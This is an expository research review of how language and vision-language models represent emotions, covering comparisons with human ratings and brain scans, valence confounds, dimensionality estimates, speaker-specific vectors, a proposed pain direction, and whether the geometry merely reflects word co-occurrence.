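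Many of Gemini's errors involved context. When a sledder narrowly missed a car, people mostly reported relief, but Gemini's top answer was amusement. When a player's high-five went ignored, people reported awkwardness, while Gemini's answers were interest and admiration.

### Comparing the maps with brain activity

Du and colleagues claim that Qwen2-VL's map predicts human brain activity better than the map based on people's own ratings. They used brain scans from five people who had watched the same videos. In one analysis, they moved a small sphere through the brain and, at each position, compared the similarity of activity patterns with the similarity of videos on each map. In the other, they used ridge regression to predict the activity in each voxel (a small cube of brain tissue) from the videos' 30 coordinates, and tested the predictions on videos left out of the fitting.

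In the preprint, Qwen2-VL scored higher than the category ratings, the dimension ratings and the two combined, reaching up to 160% of the score of the best map built from human ratings. The advantage appeared in the temporoparietal junction, a region involved in thinking about other people's minds, but also in high-level visual cortex and in an area that responds to motion. It may arise because Qwen2-VL's coordinates carry information about what was on the screen, since the model was given the videos and prompted to describe their content before choosing. For example, a coordinate for craving might detect food.

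Zhao reports that the link to brain activity remained after the researchers removed visual information, motion and general semantic content. A standard way to do this is to calculate

unique share = R²(controls + emotion coordinates) − R²(controls),

where the controls are measures of what the video looks like, how it moves and what it is about. If the coordinates still add something, recognizing food or dogs can't be the whole explanation, unless the controls measured content poorly. The journal version's claim, as Zhao gives it, is also a little more modest than the preprint's. In areas for social cognition such as the temporoparietal junction, predictions from the model equal or exceed those from human ratings.

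This is good evidence that the model's map captures something related to viewers' brain responses, but weaker evidence that it reflects human emotion better than questionnaires do. The ratings came from different people than the brain scans, and they reduce each video to answers on fixed scales, while the model's choices can draw on anything in the video. The sphere analysis may also be biased, because it used only videos whose brain responses a regression could predict well. The preprint's description of that step doesn't name the regression's inputs, but if they included Qwen2-VL's coordinates, the selection would favor Qwen2-VL.

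Du and colleagues also found that Qwen2-VL matched the brain better than Llama, and concluded that seeing is needed for a brain-like map of emotion. The comparison can't establish this because the models have different developers, sizes and training data, and Llama received only one short caption per video on each trial. Giving Qwen2-VL the captions instead of the videos would be a fairer test. If its advantage disappeared, that would mean the advantage came from the information in the videos rather than from a better concept of emotion learned by training on images.

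### How much of the agreement is valence?

Suppose half of the videos are pleasant and half unpleasant. Three-quarters of random triplets then contain two of one kind and one of the other, so valence alone identifies an odd one out. If a person always goes by valence when it settles the matter, a judge that knows nothing else and guesses on the remaining quarter will match that person on

.75 + .25 × ⅓ ≈ 83%

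of trials. The task needs no labels, but it doesn't escape valence.

The same problem affects tables of similarities. Let b be the share of variance in both tables that comes from whether two emotions have the same valence, and let w be the correlation that remains after removing that contrast. If the two tables agree on the contrast, the overall correlation is

r = b + (1 − b)w, so w = (r − b) / (1 − b).

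| Overall correlation | w if b = .3 | w if b = .5 | w if b = .7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .93 (Claude 3.5 and English speakers) | .90 | .86 | .77 |
| .74 (GPT-3 embeddings and English speakers) | .63 | .48 | .13 |
| .72 (Korean and English speakers) | .60 | .44 | .07 |

Claude agrees with English speakers closely enough that much of the agreement must come from distinctions finer than valence, unless valence dominates the table even more than is assumed in the last column. Valence could account for most of the correlation for GPT-3, and for most of the correlation between Korean and English speakers. The calculation is rough because it treats valence as two groups and ignores differences in degree.

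The 2022 study by Kwon, Wager and Phillips predicted human similarity ratings from each set of embeddings and found that valence accounted for much of the error. It concluded that the embeddings rely on valence too heavily, but the opposite seems more likely. Word2vec correlates with human ratings at only .34, so it predicts nearly the same similarity for every pair, and its errors correlate with the human ratings at about √(1 − .34²) = .94. People should therefore rate near-synonyms such as horror and terror as more similar than word2vec predicts. However, the study lists that pair among those whose similarity the embeddings overestimate, and elation and sadness among those they underestimate, which suggests that the sign of the errors was reversed. If so, the embeddings rely on valence too little, which would also fit Han and Watanabe's finding that embeddings group joy with anger.

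Some indirect evidence suggests that models and people agree on distinctions among pleasant emotions and among unpleasant ones. Several of Qwen2-VL's coordinates separate pleasant videos from one another and match human categories moderately well, including craving (.79), aesthetic appreciation (.67), adoration (.63) and nostalgia (.56). The matches are weaker for unpleasant categories such as anxiety (.47), anger (.46) and especially disgust (.27). Pleasant categories may be easier to match because the videos often show distinctive content, such as food, landscapes or baby animals.

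A direct test could use existing data. For words, one would correlate human and model similarities separately for pairs of pleasant emotions and pairs of unpleasant ones. Each correlation would need its own noise ceiling, because similarities vary less within one half of the scale, which lowers correlations even if the model is just as good. For videos, one would keep only triplets in which all three have similar valence. If the videos were evenly divided between pleasant and unpleasant, and the 30,000 human judgments were a random sample of triplets, about 7,500 judgments would qualify.

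### Do a model's answers match its activations?

Almost all of this section is about models' answers. Their activations could have a different geometry, and sometimes they seem to. Okawa and colleagues found a more human-like hierarchy in Llama's outputs than in its internal representations, and the models that Sun and colleagues tested rated arousal better than the axis fitted to Llama's activations predicted it.

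*Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference* (2023) used representational similarity analysis to compare each artificial neuron's responses to 27 emotions in a language model with people's ratings of those emotions on 14 attributes. This analysis can identify neurons that track an attribute, but it may miss structure that appears only across thousands of neurons. The more human annotators agreed on an emotion, the better the model recognized it (r = .80).

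Comparing GPT-3's embeddings (.74) with GPT-4o's answers (.91) can't show whether answers are generally more human-like than internal vectors, because the models differ too. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing both within the same model, for general vocabulary. It correlates word similarities derived from the model's word associations and forced choices with those derived from its activations at each layer, across 500,000 word pairs. Adding Kwon and colleagues' human ratings to this design would give three correlations for emotion words: answers with people, activations with people, and answers with activations. If the first were high and the other two low, the model's answers would match human similarity judgments even though its activations did not, at least at the layers and word positions tested.

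## What structure is left after valence and arousal, and does any human theory predict it?

Emotion representations in language models have plenty of structure beyond valence and arousal, but there is little evidence so far that any of it falls outside human theories of emotion. The most striking possible exception is a pain direction almost perpendicular to the fear direction, but that angle is mainly a result of what the researchers subtracted.

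The first two principal components explain about 40% of the variance among the emotion vectors in both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemma 2 27B. In Gemma, the third explains another 11.6%, and the remaining 48% is spread across smaller components that nobody has named. Gemma's first two components match human ratings of valence and arousal imperfectly, so valence and arousal account for only about 20% of its variance through those components.

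Some of the remaining structure must be meaningful, because fear and anger are similar in valence and arousal but fall into separate clusters in both models. Averaging 1,200 stories per emotion should also remove most random error, though it would not remove systematic differences in style, such as those between playful and grieving stories.

### How many dimensions are there?

A common estimate is the participation ratio,

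PR = (Σ λ(k))² / Σ λ(k)²,

where λ(k) is the variance along axis k. If m axes have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is m. If one axis has 80% of the variance and another has 20%, it is 1.47.

Choi and Weber report a ratio of about 17 for Gemma-2-9B and 9 to 14 for Mistral-7B. The number of emotions limits this ratio, since the 20 in Gemma's map can span at most 19 dimensions and the 16 in Mistral's at most 15. Using classifier accuracy as the distance pushes the ratio toward that limit.

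Suppose ten emotions are pleasant and ten unpleasant, and a classifier separates any two of the same valence with .95 accuracy and any two of opposite valence with .99 accuracy. The participation ratio is 18.4, even though valence is the only organized axis. Choi and Weber also tried rescaling accuracy so that chance performance counts as zero distance, but that lowers the ratio in this example only to 16.6.

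Noise also raises the ratio, because random errors in the distances look like extra dimensions. The smallest classes had about 100 comments each, so some classifiers were tested on only about 40 comments. With that few, an accuracy of .95 has a standard error of about .03, nearly as large as the gap between .95 and .99. Choi and Weber don't treat 17 as the number of emotional dimensions.

The story-based vectors give a much lower participation ratio. In Gemma 2 27B at layer 31, the first three components explain 52% of the variance, and their individual shares put the ratio between 6.4 and 9.6 no matter how the remaining 48% is distributed. For Claude, the shares of the first two components put the ratio below about 11. Both models therefore have a lower ratio for 171 emotions than Gemma-2-9B has for 20.

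A low ratio doesn't rule out Cowen and Keltner's 27 dimensions, because small components barely affect it. To apply their reliability rule here, someone would have to extract the vectors twice, from stories on two separate sets of 50 topics, and count the components from one half that also order the emotions in the other. They would first have to generate the 205,200 stories again, because Hollowell released the vectors but not the stories.

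Hollowell does offer one check on new text. For each pair of emotions, the study correlated the activation of the two vectors over 831,703 tokens of ordinary documents, then compared these correlations with the cosine similarities of the vectors. The two tables agreed at .907. But much of this agreement is arithmetic. For vectors a and b, and activations with covariance matrix Σ, the correlation between the two activation profiles is

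aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

which is exactly the cosine similarity if the activations vary equally in every direction. A useful control would rotate all 171 vectors together into a random orientation, which preserves their cosines, and repeat the comparison. Only agreement beyond that baseline would be evidence that the finer structure matters in natural text.

### Dominance and appraisals

Dominance is the obvious candidate for the third component, since it could separate anger from fear. Hollowell reports that Reichman and colleagues (2025) found a small emotional subspace in open models whose leading components qualitatively resemble valence and dominance, and that it generalized across datasets, languages and model families. If they are right, Osgood's potency factor has a counterpart in these models. But a qualitative resemblance is weak evidence for dominance in particular, because an axis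 from "proud" to "ashamed", for example, could be dominance or valence.

Hollowell did not test Gemma's third component against dominance, but suggests doing so with Mohammad's 2025 lexicon. The third component partly reflects arousal, since adding it to the second raises the correlation with human arousal ratings from .67 to .75. If the two components are uncorrelated across the rated emotions, this implies that the third alone correlates with arousal at about .34.

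The test also needs a sensible standard for success. If a component has no correlation with valence ratings, its correlation with dominance ratings cannot exceed

√(1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between the two sets of ratings. Across general vocabulary, r was .72 in the 2013 norms and .49 in Mohammad's 2018 list, so the limits would be .69 and .87. A correlation of .5 would therefore be a fairly strong result. It still wouldn't explain much of the map. Even at .69, dominance would account for only about 5.5% of Gemma's total variance through this component.

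Appraisals could account for more of the remaining structure because there are more of them. Guilt and anger differ in whom a person blames, and Gemma puts them in different clusters, but a theory of separate emotion categories predicts that too. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, by Tak and colleagues, offers more direct evidence. Choi and Weber describe it as finding that models process emotion in specific places, in a way consistent with appraisal theory. That supports a role for appraisals in working out what someone feels, but it doesn't show how far appraisals of control or responsibility separate the emotion vectors.

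One could measure that by predicting the vectors from human appraisal ratings and calculating how much of the vectors' variance the ratings explain. Kwon and colleagues' 2022 study covers 58 words and 14 appraisals. With vectors for those words, shuffled ratings would explain about 25% of the variance on average (14/57), so the real ratings would have to do clearly better. Researchers should also fix the list of appraisals in advance, because otherwise almost any axis will eventually match something a person could appraise.

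### One map for each speaker

Claude has a second set of emotion vectors that ordinary taxonomies don't describe. Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, each with a randomly chosen emotion, such as an excited person talking to a melancholy assistant. They then extracted vectors for both parties' emotions from the person's turns, and again from the assistant's turns.

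The vectors depended on whether the emotion belonged to whoever was speaking, but little on whether it belonged to the person or the assistant. The vectors for the present speaker's anger and the other speaker's anger were nearly perpendicular, and the same was true of other emotions. Yet the two sets had very similar internal geometry, so emotions that were close together in one set were usually close in the other. The results were much the same when generic names replaced the human and assistant labels. The vectors from the third-person stories resembled those for the present speaker.

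The small cosines between the sets are unremarkable, since two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular by default. The shared geometry is the interesting part. Suppose x(e) is the position of emotion e on a map. The model could store

v_present(e) = A x(e) and v_other(e) = B x(e),

where A and B place the same map in perpendicular parts of the activation space. All the distances among emotions would be the same in both copies. Such an arrangement adds information about who has an emotion, but leaves the relations among emotions unchanged. Russell's ring could be true of both copies, or of neither.

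The arrangement may not be specific to people. In a dialogue with alternating turns, the other speaker's emotion is also the emotion of the previous turn. A monologue in which the speaker's mood changes between paragraphs would separate the two. If the "other speaker" vectors responded to the earlier mood, they would represent recent emotional context rather than another person. Repeating the extraction for something unemotional, such as each speaker's profession, would test whether the arrangement is specific to emotion. If this produced two perpendicular copies of a map of professions, it would suggest a general method of keeping track of speakers.

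One part of the finding could be more specific to emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues think the other-speaker vectors also partly encode the present speaker's likely reaction. If so, the vector for the other speaker's anger might point partly toward the present speaker's fear or guilt. That would reflect how emotions relate across people, though it would not surprise most psychologists.

### Emotions that a character doesn't show

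Sofroniew and colleagues also describe a representation of "deflected" emotion, in which a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally make them express anger. They found it while looking for a lasting representation of a character's mood, using dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it, or talked about something else. A classifier chose the right emotion out of 15 for 76% of the hidden cases and 71% of the openly expressed ones, compared with 6.7% by chance.

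The high score for hidden emotions doesn't establish that the model maintains a representation of an emotion the character is concealing. Each scenario began with a description of the character's emotional state, and the model writing the dialogue was given the hidden emotion. The dialogue could easily contain clues, such as a slightly too polite answer. The researchers also suspected this classifier of overfitting.

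A direction for deflected anger could represent anger, concealment, or a mismatch between a situation and a reply. Scenes with identical dialogue could separate these possibilities if the speaker is calm in one, hiding anger in another, and hiding something unemotional, such as a surprise party, in a third. If the direction were equally active in both scenes with hiding, it would represent concealment. A direction specific to hidden anger would still have a human counterpart in Ekman's "display rules," the social norms that govern when people show, mask or suppress what they feel. A map such as the circumplex leaves out displays of emotion because it describes similarities among the emotions themselves.

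### Longer vectors for pleasant emotions

Another candidate for the remaining structure is vector length, since pleasant emotions tend to have longer vectors in Gemma (r = .41). Hollowell found no significant correlation between length and arousal (.15), and only a weak one between length and how extreme an emotion is on the arousal component (.24). None of the human maps predicts that pleasant emotions have longer vectors. In Plutchik's wheel, distance from the center represents intensity, not pleasantness.

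Subtracting the list's average vector probably produces part of this pattern. It makes the positions on the valence component sum to zero. With 93 emotions on the negative side and 78 on the positive side, the positive ones must therefore be 93/78 = 1.19 times as far from zero on average. The effect on total length is smaller, since valence is only one component.

Distinctive writing may explain more of it. The longest vectors include "playful" and "kind" but also "hysterical". Hollowell also compared each vector's activation on stories about its emotion with its activation on ordinary documents. The difference was largest for "playful", "lazy", "amused" and "sleepy", at more than 3.8 standard deviations. It was under 1.2 for "troubled", "upset", "unhappy" and "hurt". Laziness and sleepiness aren't especially pleasant or intense, but stories about them are easy to recognize.

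Measuring each vector from the average of emotionally neutral stories, instead of from the average emotion, would remove the dependence on the list of emotions. If pleasant emotions still had longer vectors, the next step would be to repeat the test with stories by human writers. Hollowell treats length as a matter of scale, not as a sign of an emotion's importance or intensity, which seems the safest reading.

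### A pain direction

The boldest claim of separate structure concerns pain. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) extracted a pain direction from 25 open-weight models (2 to 72 billion parameters). Its main dataset had 100 sentences about pain and 100 controls, each ending in "I feel:". The paper defines pain broadly, so the pain sentences covered injury, grief, humiliation, being forced to act against one's values, and repeated failure. The controls covered fear, other negative emotions, bad events, painless bodily sensations and neutral facts. The pain direction was the average activation on the pain sentences minus the average on the controls.

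Averaged over the models, this direction had a cosine similarity of only .12 with fear and .21 with negative emotion. It seems to follow that models treat pain as something quite separate from feeling bad. But fear and negative emotion were among the controls, so the method had already subtracted much of what pain shares with them. Tagliabue and colleagues make this point themselves in the October version of the paper, and report what happens with other baselines:

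| What the researchers subtracted | Pain and fear | Pain and negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| All controls from pain, neutral sentences from the others | .12 | .21 |
| Neutral sentences from everything | .58 | .77 |
| All controls from everything | .08 | .14 |

With a common neutral baseline, pain is closer to negative emotion (.77) than fear is (.66). Subtracting an average of control concepts can change such similarities a lot. In a hypothetical example, pain, fear, negative emotion, bad events and bodily sensation all have length 1 when measured from neutral. The first four have a cosine of .6 with one another, and bodily sensation has a cosine of 0 with each of them. Subtracting the average of the five controls (fear, negative emotion, bad events, bodily sensation and neutral) from pain lowers its cosine with fear from .6 to .21.

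Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, found the same dependence on the baseline in static word embeddings, using the average of the word vectors in each sentence. So the angles alone are poor evidence for anything a language model computes. However, the language models separated pain from the controls more accurately than the embeddings did, and their pain direction overlapped more with sadness (.38, compared with .10 to .19).

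*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports that, in Llama-3.1-8B, pain has a cosine of .24 with joy, .16 with anger and .00 with calm. Pain is presumably not more like joy than like anger, so this result also makes it harder to read small cosines as distances between feelings. A likelier explanation for these cosines is that subtracting mostly unpleasant controls removed much of pain's negative valence and left something that vivid personal experiences share.

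The direction left after the subtraction looks a lot like sadness and shame. It promotes words such as "hurt", "shame", "worthless" and "rejected". When Tagliabue and colleagues added it to models writing from neutral prompts, the text moved from vague discomfort to worthlessness and failure, with almost no bodily language. Shaver's tree covers much of this, since its sadness family includes "agony", "hurt" and "shame".

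The direction also depends on who is about to speak. Tagliabue and colleagues measured it just before the model's reply in 420 short conversations. It was 0.43 standard deviations above average when the user mistreated the model and 0.60 below when the user was suffering. Of all 21 categories, it was lowest when the user was in physical pain, at 1.43 below average, which was lower than in casual chat. These results fit a direction that tracks the coming reply better than they fit a general representation of pain, because "calm" and "concern" are at the direction's opposite end and a helpful assistant answers a user with a broken arm calmly and with concern. Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge that this test cannot separate the model's own pain from the current speaker's.

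Rewriting three kinds of abuse so that users aimed the words at themselves cut the direction's rise above neutral conversations by about half. The target therefore matters, though the wording may account for some of the remaining rise. Repeating the test with two fictional people, one of whom is about to answer an insult, would show whether the direction responds to any insulted speaker.

Researchers could also check directly whether pain lies outside the emotion map, because both Tagliabue and colleagues and Hollowell used the base version of Gemma 2 27B. If P projects onto the space that the 171 emotion vectors span, the share of the pain direction v inside that space is

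‖Pv‖² / ‖v‖².

A random direction would have a share of about 170/4,608, or 3.7%. The pain vector should use the neutral baseline here. It should also be compared with a fear vector from the same short sentences, since these differ in form from the stories. If fear had a high share and pain a low one, that would be evidence that the emotion words leave out pain.

### Looking for structure that no theory predicts

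The evidence that language models contain emotional structure foreign to human theory is currently weak. The best-supported addition to the usual maps is the separate vectors for two speakers, but these track whose emotion it is rather than how emotions relate to each other. The unnamed half of Gemma's variance could still contain unfamiliar relations among emotions, but nobody has searched it properly.

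To look for remaining structure, a researcher could first predict the distances among the 171 vectors from human ratings of valence, arousal, dominance and appraisals, together with people's direct judgments of how similar the emotions are. Those judgments can capture distinctions that no theorist has named. The researcher would then look for pairs of emotions that the model places much closer together or further apart than all of these predict, and check whether the same pairs stand out in another developer's model, using stories by human writers. Pairs that stood out in both models would still need to be compared with static embeddings of the same stories, in case the two emotions merely share a vocabulary.

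## How much of the geometry comes from which words occur together?

At least in Gemma 2 27B, a large part of the geometry comes from which words occur together. Averaging fixed word vectors over the emotion stories, without running the model, reproduces most of the similarities among the model's emotion vectors. These averages match valence less well than the model's deeper layers do, and their second component hardly tracks arousal. Several experiments have found that emotion vectors respond to meaning that depends on context, but most of these experiments tested when a vector becomes active, not how close it is to other vectors.

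### Why "afraid" is close to "scared"

"Afraid" and "scared" fit into nearly the same sentences, so any method that represents words by their surroundings will place them close together. People also judge them to be similar. A model whose emotion geometry resembles human judgments could therefore have learned only which words appear in the same contexts, as static word embeddings did years earlier. Sofroniew and colleagues expected that a simple embedding model applied to their stories, "or even to the emotion words themselves", might show similar structure.

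Antonyms complicate this explanation. People use "happy" and "sad" in many of the same sentences too, so shared contexts should also put these two close together. Suppose that in a small collection of texts, four emotion words occur near four other words this often:

| | "feel" | "very" | "birthday" | "funeral" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| happy | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| glad | 10 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| sad | 10 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
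| gloomy | 10 | 10 | 0 | 3 |

The cosine similarity of "happy" and "sad" is .93, so they look like near-synonyms. But if we subtract the average of the four rows from each row, it drops to −.97, while the similarity of "happy" and "glad" stays high at .96. Researchers do the same kind of subtraction when they compute emotion vectors, so word counts could produce a valence axis in those vectors even if it isn't visible in the raw similarities. Real words also differ in formality, grammar and topic, so valence won't necessarily be the largest difference left after the subtraction. This may be why a regression on word2vec embeddings predicts valence ratings well, although word2vec's raw similarities between emotion words match people's judgments poorly.

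### The stories without the model

Hollowell's static baseline, mentioned earlier, tests this directly. It averages Gemma's fixed token vectors over the stories instead of the model's activations. No layer of the model runs, so the result depends only on which tokens the stories contain and how often, not on their order.

| Measure | Static embeddings | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 and human valence | .48 | .72 |
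| PC2 and human arousal | .18 | .67 |
| Cosine of "afraid" and "scared" | .960 | .987 |
| Cosine of "joyful" and "happy" | .916 | .977 |
| RSA with layer 31 | .88 | 1 |
| Cluster agreement with layer 31 (ARI) | .48 | .69 between repeated runs |

An RSA score of .88 means that the static similarities account for about 78% of the variance in layer 31's similarities. The other 22% must include some noise as well as whatever the network computes from context. The early layers change the geometry very little. The average score is .89 for layers 0–11 and .90 for layers 12–21, then rises to .98 by layer 26.

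The gain in valence is less certain than the table suggests. The static correlation of .48 comes from 45 words, so its 95% interval is roughly .2 to .7. Hollowell doesn't test the difference between the two correlations, which could be more reliable than that interval implies because both use the same words.

Hollowell concludes that the network has to build the arousal axis itself. This may be too strong, because the test covered only the second component, and arousal could be on the third or spread over several. Regressions on other static embeddings predict human arousal ratings moderately well, so static vectors can carry a good deal of information about arousal without having a main axis for it. Fitting an arousal axis to the static emotion vectors and testing it on held-out emotions would show how much the layers add.

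The baseline also isn't a pure measure of co-occurrence. Google trained Gemma's embedding table together with its layers, so the table may contain structure that word counts would not capture. Hollowell suggests repeating the test with another model's embeddings, which would show whether the result is specific to Gemma's table.

The .960 for "afraid" and "scared" must come largely from Claude describing the two emotions with the same vocabulary. It doesn't reflect how English speakers use those two words, because Claude's instructions kept both of them out of the fear stories. A useful control would give every token a random vector. Random vectors in 4,608 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so two emotions would have similar vectors only if their stories used the same tokens. If this control also scored near .88, most of the baseline would come from the vocabulary of the stories, and Gemma's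 learned word vectors would add little.

### When the words stay the same

In the Tylenol test described earlier, Claude's "terrified" vector was more active for 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg, although only one digit had changed and the other words are, if anything, associated with joy. The difference was largest just before the reply.

A static average can't reproduce this. If x(1) and x(8) are the fixed vectors for the two digits and the prompt has n tokens, changing the dose moves the average by

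[x(8) − x(1)] / n.

Replacing 1,000 steps with 8,000 in a message of the same length about a pleasant walk would produce the same change, so a word average has to score both replacements as equally frightening. Running the walking version on Claude would be a good control to confirm that the "terrified" vector isn't just responding to the larger number.

Sofroniew and colleagues ran three other tests of this kind:

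- **Earlier text.** A user says that their marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In early layers, the two versions hardly differ during the party description. In late layers, the difference persists, and the "happy" vector is much more active before the reply in the good version.
- **Negation.** Early layers activate an emotion's vector at the emotion word whether the user is feeling the emotion or not feeling it. By the late layers, activation for the negated version is near zero.
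- **Pronouns.** After a sentence in which one person has one emotion and a second person has another, a later reference such as "her" activates the vector for that person's emotion, again mostly in later layers.

In each case, the researchers measured the difference at a token that was identical or nearly identical across versions, so the difference had to come from context. This is strong evidence that the vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary, but weaker evidence about the geometry, because the "terrified" vector could respond to an overdose and still be exactly as far from "joyful" as it would be if word counts alone determined the distance. A researcher could test the geometry by computing emotion vectors only from pairs of texts like these, which differ in a number, a "not" or an earlier sentence, and checking whether the distances among the new vectors match those among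 the old ones.

### Removing the emotion words

Another approach is to keep the emotion but remove the words for it, as Anthropic's story prompt did. The prompt banned the emotion's name and direct synonyms, but Hollowell checked the new stories only for the name and its obvious variants, so some synonyms may remain. *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (2026), a benchmark of short scenes, is stricter. It bans about seventy words and phrases, including mentions of smiles, frowns, slumped shoulders and a tight jaw. For example, a scene shows that a character is nervous about an exam result by having them keep refreshing the web page.

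Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote 12 user messages that imply an emotion without naming it, and the matching vector was generally among the most active. Some messages contain fairly obvious clues. The angry user wants to scream, the guilty one feels terrible, and the loving one feels grateful. Hollowell tried a similar test on base Gemma, measuring at the end of the user's message, and the intended emotion ranked first in none of the 12 scenarios. Correcting for each vector's usual level of activation put the intended emotion in the top 15 every time, but Hollowell chose that correction after the first test failed and doesn't count the result as a finding.

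*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) provides a larger set of texts for this purpose. It has 192 short scenes covering Plutchik's eight emotions in six kinds of situation, each with a matched neutral version. In one scene meant to evoke rage, a man finds that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, he reads the fund's statement and sees that it has grown by 4%. Keeman argues that earlier emotion datasets, including Anthropic's stories, mark the emotion with explicit words. This is mostly wrong for Anthropic's stories, because their prompt banned such words.

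The scenes leave out emotion words, but their other words still help distinguish emotional scenes from neutral ones. Keeman ran them through VADER, a sentiment tool that mostly adds up scores for individual words, and it rated the emotional scenes as more negative than the neutral ones. The strongly scored words were ones such as "death" and "wrong", none of which name an emotion. The published test statistics imply that VADER gives a random emotional scene a lower score than a random neutral one about 69% of the time. A neural classifier that takes context into account does only slightly better, rating the emotional scene as more emotional about 73% of the time.

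VADER's scores don't track which emotion a scene is about. The median score was −.45 for amazement, which is supposed to be positive, and +.04 for rage. The scenes are therefore a good test of a model's valence axis. If the axis put amazement on the pleasant side and rage on the unpleasant side, adding up the sentiment of individual words could not explain that placement.

The neural classifier identified the right emotion in only 5.2% of the scenes, compared with 82.5% of texts containing emotion words. Random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. The drop probably exaggerates the effect of removing the words, because the classifier could also output "neutral". The combined probability of all the emotions averaged only .44, so "neutral" must often have been the most probable label.

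Classifiers trained on language models' activations do far better. Keeman's earlier study, *Whether, Not Which*, used 96 such scenes and six Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It scored classifiers by how often they rank a correct example above an incorrect one, so random guessing would score .5 and a perfect classifier 1.

| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Emotional or neutral, no emotion words | .999–1.000 |
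| Which of eight emotions, with emotion words | .999–1.000 |
| Which of eight emotions, no emotion words | .93–.99 |
| Trained with emotion words, tested without | .81–.94 |
| Trained without emotion words, tested with | .92–.96 |

The last two rows are the most useful here because a classifier that had only learned to spot words like "furious" would fail on scenes without such words. Named and implied emotions must therefore share some directions in these models. Performance dropped less in the larger models when the emotion words were missing. Vivid writing doesn't explain the near-perfect detection of emotional scenes, because 24 equally vivid neutral descriptions received an average probability of only .04 of being emotional.

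But the models reached that near-perfect detection within their first three to six layers. *Whether, Not Which* treats this as early recognition of emotional significance. We would also expect this result if ordinary words, such as "urn" in a scene about grief, revealed the emotion. A classifier trained on the average static embedding of each scene would distinguish the two explanations. If it also scored near 1, detecting emotion in these scenes would require very little understanding of context.

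The same study compared the geometry of the two kinds of text. In the instruction-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters, texts about the same emotion had a cosine similarity of .887 across the two kinds, compared with .780 for texts about different emotions. In the four other models listed, the gap was at most .015. Nearly all the similarities in those models were above .93, which suggests that the method did not remove what the texts have in common. Subtracting the average of each kind of text first might reveal a larger gap.

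### Where the vectors are most active

Emotion vectors such as "afraid" do not seem to be detectors for the emotion's name, since their activation rarely peaks on that word. Hollowell took the 20 documents that most activated each of the 171 vectors, 3,420 in all, from a collection of web text, chats and other ordinary writing. Only 148 contained the emotion's name, and activation peaked on the name in 9 of those (6.1%).

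This rules out a simple word detector, but the peak still falls on the emotion's name more often than it would on an arbitrary word. The documents averaged about 1,150 tokens, so a peak at a random position would hit a word that occurs once about 0.1% of the time. The peak's position is also an unreliable guide to what caused it. For 52.6% of the vectors, the single strongest token was a number, punctuation, a blank or a function word such as "the". Many were digits in anonymized names, as in "NAME_1 was overjoyed". In passages like that, the vector may well be responding to "overjoyed" even though it peaks on the digit. A better test would be to replace the emotion word with a neutral one and measure how far activation falls across the whole passage.

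The peaks also partly support the lexical objection. Sixteen vectors for kinds of fear had 320 top passages between them but only 72 distinct peaks. Hollowell says the group behaves like a single detector for a racing heart. At least at their extremes, these vectors seem to track stock descriptions of fear more than the differences between dread, panic and unease.

### Words that carry the effect, and situations behind the words

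One might hope to settle the matter by steering, since a vector that changes a model's behavior seems to represent more than vocabulary. Sun and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which they call lexical mediation. The tokens typical of a behavior lie in a particular region of the valence–arousal plane, so moving the activations toward that region makes those tokens more likely. "Sorry", for example, is typical of a refusal and "sure" of an agreement. Suppose a researcher adds αw to the activation just before the model chooses a token. If u(a) and u(b) are the output vectors for tokens a and b, then, ignoring normalization, the odds of a over b change by a factor of

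e^(α w · [u(a) − u(b)]).

The model may then continue in line with the token it has just produced. This account of steering is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the emotion vectors are arranged as they are. It mainly means that successful steering is poor evidence against the lexical objection, especially when researchers judge the output partly with VADER, as Sun and colleagues did.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) raises a different objection, which would apply even if a study removed every emotional word. The model might instead represent situations, along dimensions such as how constrained someone is and whether the consequences are reversible. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a researcher who looks for 171 emotions would find directions that correlate with those emotions. These emotion vectors would capture only part of a richer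 representation of situations. Peiris considers this a problem for any method that starts from human emotion categories, because such a method can't detect anything at right angles to all the chosen emotions.

The argument is a sound warning, but it weakens the comparison with human maps less than it first appears to. Appraisal theorists think emotions depend on how a person judges features of a situation such as control and reversibility, so they would count it as a success if a model's emotion vectors reflected those features. It also helps a little that the stories for all 171 emotions share the same 100 topics, although Claude could still choose different events for a relieved tenant and a desperate one.

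A sharper test would hold the events fixed and vary only whose emotion is being measured. For example, when a goal decides a match, one fan is elated and another is crushed. If the vectors distinguished the two fans, the situation alone could not explain the difference. The scenes in *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* might be suitable, because they have two characters and are automatically checked for a contrast in valence.

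### Subtracting the embeddings

For the geometry itself, the most direct control is a partial correlation. It measures how well the model's similarities match people's after removing whatever static embeddings can predict about both. If m stands for the model, h for people and e for the embeddings,

r(mh·e) = [r(mh) − r(me) r(eh)] / √{[1 − r(me)²][1 − r(eh)²]}.

Here is an illustration. The .88 is Hollowell's RSA score for Gemma, but the other two numbers are invented. Suppose the model's similarities correlate with people's at .60, and the embeddings' similarities correlate with people's at .50. Then

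r(mh·e) = (.60 − .88 × .50) / √[(1 − .88²)(1 − .50²)] = .16 / .41 ≈ .39.

If the model matched human similarity judgments only through what it shares with the embeddings, the correlation between model and human similarities would be .88 × .50 = .44, so .44 of the observed .60 is not evidence of anything beyond word choice. The embeddings explain 25% of the variance in the human judgments, and adding the model raises this to 36%. Controlling for the model instead leaves a correlation of −.07 between the embeddings and the human judgments. In this example, the model captures nearly all the information the embeddings carry about human judgments, and some that they lack.

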